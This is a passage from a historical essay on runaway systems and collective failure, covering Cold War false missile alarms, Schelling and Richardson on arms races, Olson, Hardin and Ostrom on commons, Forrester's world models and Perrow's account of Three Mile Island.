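On 9 November 1979 warning screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles heading for North America, according to a National Security Archive posting. NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation had got into the live warning display. Ten fighters took off, as did the aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists reports that the alarm ended after six minutes, when satellites showed no missiles.

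The Union also repeats the common story that a technician loaded the wrong tape, but the National Security Archive calls this story a distortion. NORAD's commander, General James Hartinger (1980), wrote after four months of tests that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

The false alarms of June 1980 came from a faulty chip that cost 46 cents. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated them for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*. NORAD continually tested its lines to the other command posts by sending messages formatted as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip began replacing some of the zeros with 2s. At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, screens at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles coming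 from submarines. Eighteen seconds later they showed more, and bomber crews started their engines.

Officers concluded within minutes that the reports were false. The satellites and radars had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and the command posts were not all seeing the same attack. Three days later the fault recurred while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the crews started their engines again. NORAD had installed a program to recognise a repetition, but the U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum to President Carter, admitted that the program had not immediately identified the error.

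NORAD then added a display of the messages it sent to the other command posts, which it had previously been unable to see. Wiener had argued thirty years earlier that control requires a return message confirming that an order has arrived correctly. NORAD also stopped testing its lines with messages in the form of attack reports.

During either this alarm or the previous one, Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, woke to a call from his military assistant, William Odom, who said that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way and then corrected the figure to 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom rang again to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dated the calls to November 1979 in its 2012 collection, but Kimball (2019) of the Arms Control Association dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date is probably right,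 because the Archive later quoted Odom's remark that he listened in on the warning conference that night.

The Soviet alarm came on 26 September 1983, when a satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He reasoned that the United States would begin a war with far more than five missiles, and he did not fully trust the satellites. Ground radar, which Physics Today describes as more reliable, showed nothing unusual. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *Man Who Saved the World From Nuclear Annihilation Dies at 77*, the satellites had detected sunlight glinting off the tops of clouds, and Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for gaps in his logbook.

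In each case, people checked the alarm against a second source of information that did not share its fault. Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had not been close to nuclear war in June 1980, because only people could order an attack and those people had judged correctly. They also reported an air of confusion after officers recognised the error, and asked whether those officers could have handled a real attack that began with stray data. The political scientist Scott Sagan later challenged such reassurances in his study of nuclear safety. Congress's auditors, the GAO, traced NORAD's computer problems mainly to poor planning and management.

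The more likely an attack already was, the more seriously an alarm should be taken. In the 18 months to June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences about signals that might have meant a threat to North America. Four of these moved to a second stage that brought in senior commanders, and none reached the last stage, which would have included the president. Four serious alarms in 18 months is about 267 in a century, so if a real attack comes once a century, only about one serious alarm in 270 is real. If the chance of an attack rises to 1 per cent in a particular week of a crisis, while the chance of a serious false alarm that week stays at about 5 per cent, roughly one serious alarm in six would be real.

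Petrov's alarm came in such a period. In 1981 the head of the KGB, Yuri Andropov, had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. Documents published by the National Security Archive (2018) show that members of the Soviet leadership feared, to varying degrees, a Western first strike in the autumn of 1983.

### Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack

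The American economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how two sides' fears of attack could feed on each other. He described a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling called the corresponding problem between countries the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

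Suppose that a country loses nothing in peace, 100 units in a war that the enemy starts, and 60 in a war that the country starts. If *p* is the chance that the enemy is about to strike, the country loses 100*p* on average by waiting and 60 by striking, so it does better to wait unless *p* is above 60 per cent. If its first strike could destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground, it might lose only 20 by striking first, and would do better to strike once *p* rose above 20 per cent. If the enemy's missiles are safe in submarines, it might lose 95 by striking first, and would have to be almost certain of an attack to gain by doing so.

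Each government knows that the other is making the same calculation, so its own readiness to strike raises the other's *p*. Schelling found that fear does not always grow this way. In his simpler models, two sides that prefer peace can remain at peace if neither initially sees much chance of an unprovoked attack. The danger depends on how large that initial chance is and how much a side gains by striking first.

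The danger to the two men on the stairs comes from what each can do to the other and what he believes the other will do. Neither gun is faulty, and no engineer could remove the danger by improving one of them. Schelling therefore thought that protecting weapons was stabilising, because it allows a government to wait, but that protecting people could be destabilising. Wiesner and York made the same point about fallout shelters. If a country was sheltering its whole population, military planners on the other side would have to consider whether it intended to attack.

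Precautions can have a similar effect. Starting the bombers' engines in June 1980 was prudent if missiles were coming, since aircraft on the ground are easy targets, but Soviet officers who saw it might have taken it for the start of an attack. After the alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether the two warning systems could set each other off. An official would not rule it out and said he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

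### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953), an English physicist and Quaker who had served in an ambulance unit in the First World War, had studied a slower kind of mutual reaction. He published a mathematical theory of arms races in 1939, and a fuller version, *Arms and Insecurity*, appeared as a printed book in 1960. If *x* and *y* are the arms of two rival countries, their rates of change are

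d*x*/d*t* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

d*y*/d*t* = *kx* − *ay* + *g*

Here *k* is how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms, *a* is how much the cost of its own arms holds it back, and *g* stands for grievances or ambitions that would make it arm even against an unarmed rival. The table shows what happens if both start with no arms, with *a* = 1 and *g* = 10.

| Years | Arms of each country if *k* = 0.5 | Arms of each country if *k* = 1.2 |
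|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 11 |
| 2 | 13 | 25 |
| 5 | 18 | 86 |
| 10 | 20 | 319 |

With *k* = 0.5 the race stops with each country at 20, because 0.5 × 20 − 20 + 10 = 0. With *k* = 1.2 each country reacts more strongly than cost restrains it, so the numbers grow without limit.

The two countries can react differently. If one has a *k* of 1.2 and the other a *k* of 0.5, the race settles with the nervous country at 55 and the calmer one at 37.5. The same nervous government can therefore reach a stable balance with one rival and enter a runaway race with another, and nobody could tell which would happen by studying that government alone.

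Richardson tested the idea on the military budgets of France and Russia and their rivals Germany and Austria-Hungary. If his equations are right, the yearly increase in the four countries' combined spending should rise in a straight line with the total. Between 1909 and 1913 the total rose from about £199 million to £289 million, with yearly increases of £5.6, £10.1, £23.8 and £50.3 million. Plotted against the total, these increases fit a straight line very well. But there are only four of them, and Richardson chose the slope and height of the line to fit them. Many other kinds of accelerating growth would fit about as well. He also left out Britain, which was then in a naval race with Germany.

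The equations have fit later data less well. Researchers who applied them to American and Soviet spending mostly found that each country's budget followed its own previous budget more closely than its rival's, as one would expect from Thomas Hughes's idea of momentum. Western estimates of Soviet spending were rough, however, so researchers could easily have missed a real reaction to the rival's spending. India and Pakistan fit the model somewhat better.

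The model also measures arms by a single number, so it cannot distinguish a missile in a submarine from one in the open, the distinction that mattered most to Schelling. It leaves out negotiations, elections and the date on which a war begins. It also assumes that each side knows what the other has. In the late 1950s American intelligence predicted a large Soviet lead in missiles, which proved not to exist. Kennedy, as Hong recounts, still speeded up the American programme and added 220 missiles, so he was responding to a belief about *y* rather than to its actual value.

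Richardson knew that governments could behave differently from his equations, which he described as showing "what people would do if they did not stop to think". The equations are most useful for showing that two countries can build up enormous forces when each wants only to keep up with the other, and they should not be used as a forecast.

### A dilemma with no technical solution

In a 1958 passage that Hong quotes, the Swiss writer Denis de Rougemont called it absurd to try to control the bomb, since "what we need to control is man". The false alarms give him some support, because they ended well through the judgement of the people on duty. But "man" here means many people, as "we" did in Wiener's remark about suicide. Even if Schelling's householder and burglar are both sensible and self-controlled, one may still shoot the other.

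Wiesner and York approached the problem from the technical side. In the Battle of Britain, they wrote, the defenders won by shooting down about 10 per cent of the attacking aircraft, because a bomber that runs that risk on every raid delivers only about ten loads before it is lost. An attacker with ten nuclear missiles for each target can lose 90 per cent of them and still destroy every target. The defence also starts late, because its designers have to know what they are defending against. Nike-Zeus, an American system meant to shoot down missile warheads over 50 to 70 cities, was obsolete before anyone could install it, because missile designers had invented decoys. Wiesner and York thought work on defences was the best way to encourage such inventions.

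Wiesner and York estimated that a Soviet attack would have killed millions of Americans in the early 1950s, tens of millions later in the decade, and perhaps 100 million by 1964. American military power had grown throughout this period. Soviet power had grown too, without making Soviet citizens any safer. They concluded that both sides faced "steadily increasing military power and steadily decreasing national security", and that this dilemma had no technical solution. The ecologist Garrett Hardin quoted the passage at the start of *The tragedy of the commons* (1968).

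Their conclusion is right about protecting cities, which no later defence has made safe from a large attack, but it is too strong as a claim about the risk of war. Wiesner and York themselves listed reinforced silos and submarines as ways to ensure that a country could still retaliate, and by Schelling's argument these technical measures make striking first less tempting.

They put their hopes in agreements between the two powers, beginning with the partial test ban of 1963. The total yield of nuclear explosions in the atmosphere had been doubling every three years, but the treaty ended American and Soviet atmospheric tests. It did not limit missiles or warheads, and the world's stock of warheads roughly doubled between 1964 and 1986, to about 70,000. The stock began to fall in the late 1980s, as the two governments agreed to destroy whole classes of missile and to let each other's inspectors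 watch the destruction.

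## From runaway machines to collective behaviour, 1965–1990

In the arms race, two governments each sought safety and put both countries in greater danger. From the mid-1960s, several American scholars tried to explain why sensible decisions so often combine to produce results like this. Few of their examples involved weapons or machines. They wrote about farmers who will not pay for their own lobby, herders who ruin their pasture, and cities that decline further the more their officials try to help.

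### Olson on groups with a common interest

Economists and political scientists had mostly assumed that people with a common interest will act together to further it. The American economist Mancur Olson (1932–1998) thought this held only for small groups. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), he argued that rational, self-interested people in a large group will leave the work to others, even if they all want the result and agree on how to get it.

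He started from a competitive market. Wheat farmers all want a higher price, and together they could raise it by growing less. But no single farm grows enough to affect the price, so a farmer who cuts his crop has less to sell at the same price. Each one grows as much as he profitably can, the price falls, and they may all earn less.

Suppose the 10,000 farmers ask the government to support the price instead. The support would be worth $1,000 a year to each farmer, and the campaign would cost $1 million, or $100 each. If they all paid and the campaign succeeded, each would be $900 better off in the first year. But a farmer who keeps his $100 still gets the higher price if the campaign succeeds, and his share is only a ten-thousandth of the budget.

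Olson argued that a sensible farmer had no need to pay just to keep others paying, because nobody in so large a group would notice one missing payment. He pointed out that even with the help of patriotism, a common culture and the need for law and order, no major state in modern history had managed to live on voluntary contributions, and all of them relied on taxes.

He allowed two exceptions, the first of which is a small group. In *collective action*, an encyclopaedia article republished after his death, Olson (2008) explained that each member of a group of ten identical members gets a tenth of the benefit of whatever he does for the group, while each member of a group of a million gets a millionth. Two large firms may therefore lobby for their industry without being compelled to. If one member is much bigger than the rest, it may pay for nearly everything while the others contribute nothing,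 which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

The other exception is a group with what Olson called selective incentives, which are rewards or penalties that depend on whether a person has contributed. Trade unions often made membership a condition of employment. American farm organisations took their dues out of the rebates that farmers received from associated cooperatives and insurance companies. A lobby's membership may therefore overstate how many people care about its politics, since many may have joined for the insurance.

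Olson's argument also applies to Michels's finding that most members of the German Social Democratic Party stayed away from meetings and so lost control of their officials. Monitoring an official takes up a member's evenings, and every other member benefits whether or not they help. On Olson's reasoning, a member could care a great deal about the party and still skip its meetings.

Olson's argument is too strong as a prediction. According to the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, it became known as the "zero contribution thesis", but people usually contribute something. In laboratory experiments where players can either keep their money or put it into a fund that benefits everyone, they typically put in around half at first. They give less as the rounds go on, unless they can talk to one another or punish those who hold back. So Olson was right that a common interest is not enough to keep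 a large group going, but he underestimated how willing its members are to contribute at first.

### Hardin's pasture

The ecologist Garrett Hardin (1915–2003) began *The tragedy of the commons* with Wiesner and York's conclusion that the arms race had no technical solution. He defined a technical solution as one that requires new techniques from the natural sciences and little or no change in people's values. He compared problems without one to noughts and crosses, where skill can't beat an opponent who understands the game. A player can win only by doing something outside the game, and Hardin's example was hitting the opponent over the head. He thought population growth was a problem of this kind.

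His illustration came from an 1833 pamphlet by the English writer William Forster Lloyd. Herders share a pasture open to all. A herder who adds an animal keeps everything it earns, while all the herders share the damage it does to the grass. Suppose there are ten herders, and each extra animal earns its owner 10 but does 20 in damage. A herder who adds one bears only 2 of the damage and comes out 8 ahead. If all ten add one, the damage totals 200, so each herder earns 10 but bears 20, a net loss of 10.

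Understanding this does not help any of the herders. If the other nine have each already added an animal, the tenth loses 18 by holding back and 10 by adding one too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* treats the logic of collective action as a many-player prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do.

The number of herders matters a great deal, as the same figures show.

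| Herders | Owner's share of the damage | Owner's gain from adding one animal alone | Each herder's result if all add one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | −10 | −10 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| 10 | 2 | 8 | −10 |
| 100 | 0.2 | 9.8 | −10 |

A single owner would never add the animal, which is the usual argument for private property. Hardin accepted that argument for land but pointed out that nobody can fence the air or the sea, so he wanted laws or taxes there. In the example with ten herders, any charge above 8 per extra animal would stop them from adding more.

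Hardin distrusted appeals to conscience. He argued that people who respond to a request to have fewer children will leave fewer descendants, and if they pass on their scruples by heredity or upbringing, those scruples will die out. An appeal also carries two contradictory messages, that the listener is a bad citizen if he refuses and a fool if he agrees while everyone else carries on. Hardin preferred "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon", and his model was the parking meter, which lets drivers stay as long as they like but makes long stays expensive.

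He realised that officials who enforce such rules need watching too, and called for "corrective feedbacks" to keep them honest, but did not say what these would be. The political scientist Beryl Crowe replied in 1969 that after a public outcry creates an agency to protect a commons, the public tends to lose interest and the industry concerned gradually takes the agency over. Selznick saw something similar in the Tennessee Valley. One would also expect it from Olson's argument, since a few firms with a lot at stake can organise and millions of consumers cannot.

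Hardin also claimed that herders would go on adding animals "without limit". But each extra animal earns less as the grass gets thinner, so a herder who bears a tenth of the damage will stop adding animals once another would earn less than that herder's share of the damage it causes. The pasture will still carry too many animals. Whether it is ruined depends on how well the grass recovers, and the herders' incentives don't determine that.

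Hardin's main application of his argument, to population growth, has held up badly. He thought that freedom to have children would ruin everyone, and that no prosperous population had stopped growing for long. The world average fell from about five children per woman in the late 1960s to a little over two by the mid-2020s. China used compulsion, but most of the countries where the birth rate fell did not. The likeliest reason is that parents, unlike herders adding cattle to a common, pay a large part of the cost of each child themselves. That cost rose as schooling lengthened and women's earnings increased.

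### Ostrom on commons that people governed themselves

The herders in Hardin's example never talk to one another. Ostrom (1933–2012) collected studies of real pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals. She showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that users had often managed them well for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state.

In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule forbade citizens from sending more cows to the summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Anyone could check this by looking at a neighbour's hay. A local official fined offenders and kept half of each fine, which gave him a reason to look for violations.

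At Alanya, in Turkey, about a hundred fishermen had been fighting over the best places to set their nets. In the 1970s they worked out a list of named sites, spaced so that the nets did not interfere with one another. Each September they drew lots for a starting site. Every day until January each boat moved one site east, and after that one site west, so every fisherman had the same chance at the best places. Anyone who stayed too long at a good site would soon meet the fisherman whose turn it was, so enforcing the rule took almost no effort.

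Ostrom compared such cases with others where users had failed, including two more Turkish fisheries. She concluded that most of the long-lived arrangements met the following conditions:

- It was clear who could use the resource and where it ended.
- The rules suited local conditions, and those who got more also contributed more.
- Most of the people subject to the rules could take part in changing them.
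- The monitors were users themselves or answered to them.
- Penalties were light for a first offence and grew with repetition.
- Users had a cheap and quick way to settle disputes.
- The government let them make their own rules.
- Where the resource was part of a larger one, there were organisations at several levels.

Better monitoring reduces the fine needed to prevent cheating. A fine of 9 will stop Hardin's herder if he is sure of being caught. If he has an even chance of being caught, the fine has to be above 16, and at one chance in ten, above 80. Törbel could manage with modest fines because cheating was easy to see.

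Ostrom refuted the claim that users of a commons cannot escape ruin unless an outsider imposes a solution, and Hardin later said that he should have written about the "unmanaged" commons. A 2010 review of 91 later studies found fairly good support for her conditions. Her own cases were small, each involving 50 to 15,000 people who depended heavily on the resource, and she had looked for arrangements that had lasted. By contrast, the atmosphere has billions of users, and nobody can draw a boundary around it. The arms race required only two governments to agree, which by Olson's reckoning should have been fairly easy. But for years the Soviet Union refused or tightly limited inspection on its territory, so the arms race did not meet Ostrom's condition on monitoring.

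### Schelling's neighbourhoods

Thomas Schelling had been the most helpful critic of Olson's book, according to its preface. In his own work on groups, he studied results that can surprise the people who produce them. Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, asked what happens if people of two kinds care a little about who their neighbours are.

The rule is that anyone with too few of his own kind among the neighbours on either side moves to the nearest place where there are enough. On a street of eight households in the order XXOOXXOO, where everyone wants at least half of his immediate neighbours to be like himself, all eight are content. If one of the first pair of Os leaves town, the order becomes XXOXXOO. The other O of that pair now has an X on each side, so he moves to join the remaining Os, and the street becomes XXXXOOO. One departure and one move have separated the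 two groups completely, although everyone was content with the original mixed street.

Schelling placed 70 counters of two kinds in a random line and counted the four nearest neighbours on each side of each counter. At first, 26 counters had fewer than half of their own kind around them. After two rounds of moves, every counter had at least half, the line had formed six solid blocks of about 12, and over 80 per cent of neighbours were alike. A line of alternating Xs and Os would also have met the condition for every counter. The moves led away from such patterns because a counter that left a mixed area lowered the share of its own kind there and raised it in the area it joined, which made others of its kind more likely to follow.

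He got similar results with coins on a board of squares. If players wanted half of their neighbours to be alike, they ended up with at least four like neighbours for every unlike one. If they wanted only about a third, the ratio was below 1.5 to 1. So mild preferences do not always produce sharp separation, and a fairly small change in preferences can greatly change how separated the groups become.

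Schelling deliberately left out two other causes of segregation, organised discrimination and differences in income, and wrote that his subject might rank only third behind them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *The Schelling Model* (2012), admires the model as a demonstration that individual actions can add up to something nobody wants, but says it has "absolutely nothing to do" with how racial segregation in America began. American property deeds forbade sales to Black buyers, and federal officials refused to insure mortgages in Black districts. This history fits Melman's view that people are captives only of other people. But Schelling's model produces separation without anyone in charge, so Melman's view cannot be true of every case. A map of a divided city is not enough to tell whether someone imposed the division or it arose from many individual choices.

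### Forrester's misleading systems

Jay Forrester (1918–2016) came to the subject as an engineer. *Jay Wright Forrester* (Lane and Sterman, 2011) describes how he worked on servomechanisms and early digital computers at MIT, then used what he learned about feedback to simulate companies and cities. His background was therefore close to Wiener's, but he was far more willing to apply the mathematics to society.

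His models have two kinds of quantity. A level, which later writers call a stock, is an amount that builds up over time, such as a population. A rate is a flow into or out of a level, such as births or deaths. Feedback arises because levels affect rates, as when a larger population has more births. Delays arise because a level takes time to change, so its effects may continue long after the inflow has stopped.

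In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) described a pattern in his work with troubled companies. The managers could each explain sensibly what they were doing about the problem. But when he put all their policies into one model, the policies together were often sufficient to cause the problem. As it got worse, the managers did more of the same.

Forrester thought cities behaved the same way. With John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, he built a model in which a declining city builds cheap housing to help the poor. More poor people move in, until there are too few jobs for them and conditions are again as bad as elsewhere. The new buildings also take up land that employers might have used. Forrester concluded that most policies make little difference to a social system, and that people tend to push the few points where it responds strongly in the wrong direction.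 He also concluded that a policy that helps for five or ten years usually does harm later.

The housing example depends on how fast poor people move between cities and how many employers want the land, but Forrester gives no measurements of either. He admitted that he had not derived his models from statistics, and held that people already have enough information but cannot work out its consequences. That is much more plausible for a company, whose managers can describe their own policies, than for a whole city, where nobody knows all the reasons why people move.

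In 1970 Forrester built a model of the world for the Club of Rome, a private group of about 50 people from many countries. It tracked five main quantities: population, capital investment, natural resources, pollution, and the share of capital used in farming. Forrester started the simulation in the year 1900 and tested policy changes that took effect in 1970.

| Change in 1970 | What happens in the model |
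|---|---|
| None | Resources decline, and population stops growing around 2020 and then slowly falls |
| 75% less use of resources | Growth continues until pollution causes a crisis, and within 20 years population falls to a sixth of its peak |
| 20% more investment | A pollution crisis comes before resources run short |
| 20% more investment and half the birth rate | Population dips and rises again, and the pollution crisis comes at about the same time |
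| 40% less investment, half the birth rate, half the pollution and 20% less food production | Population settles, and the quality of life rises by about half |

Forrester found the result in the second row most telling, because success with one problem led directly to a worse one. He warned that people might be "overwhelmed by a social and economic system we have created but can't control".

### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

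Members of Forrester's group then built a more detailed model around the same five subjects. Meadows, Meadows and colleagues argued in *The Limits to Growth* (1972) that two positive feedback loops drive the world economy. More people have more children, and more factories produce the means to build more factories. The limits work through negative feedback, but with long delays. If industry grows by 5 per cent a year and its damage takes ten years to show, industry will be 63 per cent above the safe level by the time anyone notices the problem.

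In the book's best-known run, which assumes no major change in how people behave, industry uses up cheap resources and must spend more and more capital to get the rest. As Scene on Radio's *At the Tipping Point* (2024) summarises it, food supply falls in the first decades of this century and population falls sharply by around 2050. In a run with twice the resources, pollution ends growth instead. If population stops growing in 1975 and industrial capital in 1985, the world is comfortable for a time, but resources still run down. It stays comfortable only if people also recycle, pollute less and look after the soil.

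The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's model in a 1973 article subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He complained that not one of its relationships came from empirical studies. In the model, for example, more food per person raised the birth rate, whereas richer and better-fed countries generally had lower birth rates. The model also left out prices, which rise when something is scarce and encourage people to use less of it or find a substitute. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974) replied in *The debate on World dynamics* that each curve in the model showed the effect of one factor with the others held constant, so figures from real countries, where everything varies at once, could not refute it. This is a fair point about method, but they still needed evidence for the curves.

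In an interview in *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, Nordhaus said that his opponents' real contribution was to make explicit and quantitative what people had until then grasped only as an impression. Allen (1975), in the RAND critique *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated how suitable their model was.

A group at the University of Sussex ran the models and published *Models of Doom* in 1973. When they assumed continuing technological progress in the areas where the MIT team had left it out, the catastrophes were postponed indefinitely. The two sides differed on whether improvements come once or continue. If industry grows by 3 per cent a year and pollution per unit of output is halved once, total pollution returns to its original level in about 23 years. In Forrester's run with that change, the crisis came 20 years later. If pollution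 per unit falls by 4 per cent every year, total pollution keeps falling. Neither group could prove whether such progress would last for a century.

Nordhaus returned to the question twenty years after the book appeared. He estimated that limited resources and environmental damage would slow economic growth by roughly a third of a percentage point a year, a real loss but far short of collapse (Nordhaus, 1992).

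Others compared the runs of *The Limits to Growth* with what had happened. In 2008 the Australian physicist Graham Turner found that the figures for 1970 to 2000 followed the best-known run closely. In 2021 the analyst Gaya Herrington, using a later version of the model and more recent data, found a better match with two other runs, one with twice the resources and one with rapid technical progress. According to the foreword to a Hungarian edition, *A növekedés határai*, the figures up to 2020 fit one of the book's runs and no other, but Herrington's comparison does not support this.

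None of these matches is a strong test, because the runs differ little until growth stops. A model that extended the growth of the 1960s without limits would also have fitted fairly well. Forrester's simpler model made riskier predictions, and they failed. In its basic run, quality of life peaked in the 1950s and population stopped growing by about 2020. But average life expectancy rose from under 50 years in 1950 to over 70, and world population was still growing by about 70 million a year in the mid-2020s.

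Even with perfect data, the models would have left out Olson's problem. In a sentence that the Club of Rome still quotes, Meadows and colleagues called the danger of overshoot "easily solvable if human society decided to act". But human society does not decide as a single body. Each government that limits its own industry bears the whole cost and shares the benefit with everyone else, like a herder who sells a cow. The models can show what would happen if every government limited its industry, but they cannot represent the incentives that keep governments from doing so.

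### Whether attention really shifted

In 1967 the British anthropologist Edmund Leach gave the BBC's Reith Lectures under the title *A Runaway World?* He began by saying that men had become like gods, and asked why people with so much power over nature should feel afraid. He thought the fear came from people wrongly seeing themselves as detached observers of the world, when they should accept responsibility for shaping it. Only one of his six lectures was mainly about machines, and the others ranged over nature, morality, education and people's treatment of outsiders. But because Leach traced the fear to how people saw themselves, the lectures are weak evidence that worry had shifted from runaway machines to runaway societies. His advice would not protect a shared pasture, which one herder cannot save alone, however responsible he feels.

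Hong finds a different shift in the 1960s. As computers began to do things that had seemed to require thought, people who wanted to say what made humans special turned from intelligence to emotion. In 1963 the psychologist Ulric Neisser wrote that computer intelligence was "inhuman" because it had no emotional basis and only shallow motives. He thought this was harmless in technical work but extremely important if people used computers for social decisions. Hong writes about individual minds and machines, and hardly at all about how the choices of many people combine.

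Fears of machines were still common. People in Pomona, California, noticed that nearby test launches of missiles opened their automatic garage doors, and worried that opening a garage door might launch a missile. In the film *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), the American government gives an intelligent computer control of its missiles, and the computer takes over the world. *WarGames* and *The Terminator* followed in the 1980s. Hong's evidence, like this list, consists of chosen examples, so it can show that the old fear persisted but not whether it grew or shrank.

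*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* argues that by the late 1960s critics were asking who designs a technology and who benefits from it, as well as whether the designer can control it. In 1973 the planners Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber called questions of social policy "wicked" problems because people disagree about what would count as a solution. Hardin's herders have a simpler problem, since they would all prefer a healthy pasture.

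The arguments about collective behaviour were not new either. Lloyd described overgrazing on common land thirty years before Butler wrote about machines, and Richardson published his theory of arms races in 1939. Wiener's first book on cybernetics dealt with markets and wars as well as machines. He feared people who governed like machines more than Dubarle's governing machine.

The main change after 1965 was better theory, especially about outcomes that nobody chose. Wiener could only say that competition among several players is often unstable. By 1990, Olson had explained why the size of a group matters, Schelling had shown that mild preferences can have large effects, and Ostrom had listed conditions under which people avoid such outcomes.

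Writers in this period described two of the other failures in societies as well as in machines. Forrester thought officials could not predict the effects of their policies, and in the same decade Weizenbaum said much the same about programmers and large programs. The delays in *The Limits to Growth* work like the one in Wiener's bottle factory but last decades, whereas the missile crews still had only minutes to act.

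The clearest examples of the failure of wrong purpose were still machines and offices that carried out a badly worded order. Olson's farmers and Hardin's herders know what they want, and better instructions would not help them. Meadows and colleagues came closest to describing this failure in collective behaviour when they argued that endless growth was the wrong goal.

The idea of dependence did not pass into the study of collective behaviour either, and Ellul, Weizenbaum and Winner remained its main theorists. They thought dependence was dangerous because people who cannot do without a system lose the power to refuse it. For users of a commons, however, it can be an advantage. Ostrom found that people who got most of their living from a pasture or fishery had the best reason to make rules for it and to make sure their neighbours followed them.

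## Accidents as a test of the claim, 1979–2010

The operators of a nuclear power station cannot look inside the reactor, so they work out its condition from instruments. On 28 March 1979 the instruments at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, misled them for more than two hours, and much of the reactor's core melted. The American sociologist Charles Perrow (1925–2019) concluded that in some systems such accidents are bound to happen, however careful people are. Winner had argued in 1977 that people cannot direct what they do not understand, but Perrow's version was easier to compare with the record of real accidents.

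### A stuck valve at Three Mile Island

The reactor heated water under high pressure, and this water heated a second supply, the feedwater, which boiled and drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, with a cushion of steam at the top, kept the pressure steady. A reactor's core goes on giving off heat after it shuts down, at first about 6 per cent of its full output, so water must keep covering it. The NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, from the agency that regulates American reactors, and Perrow's article *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) describe how the operators lost that water:

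1. At about 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, as their designers had intended.
2. Emergency feedwater pumps started, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, so no water got through.
3. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve above the pressurizer opened. It should have closed again when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and cooling water escaped as steam. The control room indicator showed it as closed, because the indicator registered only the signal sent to the valve.
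4. Other pumps began forcing emergency water into the reactor, and the operators saw the level in the pressurizer rise. No instrument measured the level in the reactor itself, which was normally always full, so they assumed that a full pressurizer meant a covered core.
5. Their training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without its cushion of steam a surge of pressure could damage the system. They cut back the emergency water.
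6. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate, and the operators turned them off. The core overheated, and over half of it melted.

About two hours into the accident, a newcomer to the control room realised what was wrong, and the crew closed a second valve behind the stuck one.

There had been other signs. The pipe below the relief valve was hot, but the valve had been leaking for weeks. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*, instruments above the core went off the top of their scale after about 32 minutes, and the operators decided that they had failed, as several others really had. So many alarms were sounding that the crew had to turn some off, and at one point the computer printout was an hour and a half behind.

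The president's commission on the accident put most of the blame on the operators. Perrow replied that their actions became errors only in hindsight. An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in September 1977 was good evidence for this. The same type of valve stuck open there, and the operators also cut back the emergency water, but the plant was running at only about 9 per cent of capacity and the crew found the valve in time. Their shift supervisor, Mike Derivan, later defended the Pennsylvania crew in *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*.

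An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, urged the company to warn its customers. Some colleagues feared that leaving the water on would fill the pressurizer, and they were still debating it when the second accident happened. The company then sent out new instructions. Within months these proved dangerous at another plant, and the company went back to something close to the old ones. The right response depended on the kind of leak, which operators could not always identify at the time.

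The accident destroyed the reactor but did very little harm outside it. The NRC estimates that the two million people living nearby received an average of about 1 millirem of radiation, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray.

### Perrow's normal accidents

Perrow's explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the fact that no design, part or operator is perfect, so every large system has small failures all the time. Most do no harm, because a backup takes over. But in a system with interactive complexity, the parts can affect one another in ways that operators do not expect or see, and two or three small failures may combine to defeat the backups. If the system is also tightly coupled, there is no slack or delay between steps, so the trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Perrow called the result a system accident, or a normal accident. By "normal" he meant that such accidents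 come from the way the system is built, even if they are rare.

He plotted technologies and organisations on a chart with these two properties as its axes. The table lists one example from each corner and who should be in charge when something goes wrong.

| System | Interactions | Coupling | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | Complex | Tight | Both the centre and the people on the spot |
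| Dam | Simple | Tight | The centre |
| University | Complex | Loose | The people on the spot |
| Post office | Simple | Loose | Either |

Engineers can understand what is happening to a failing dam even when they cannot save it. Unexpected things often happen at a university, but if a lecturer falls ill, a colleague can take the class or the students can wait a week.

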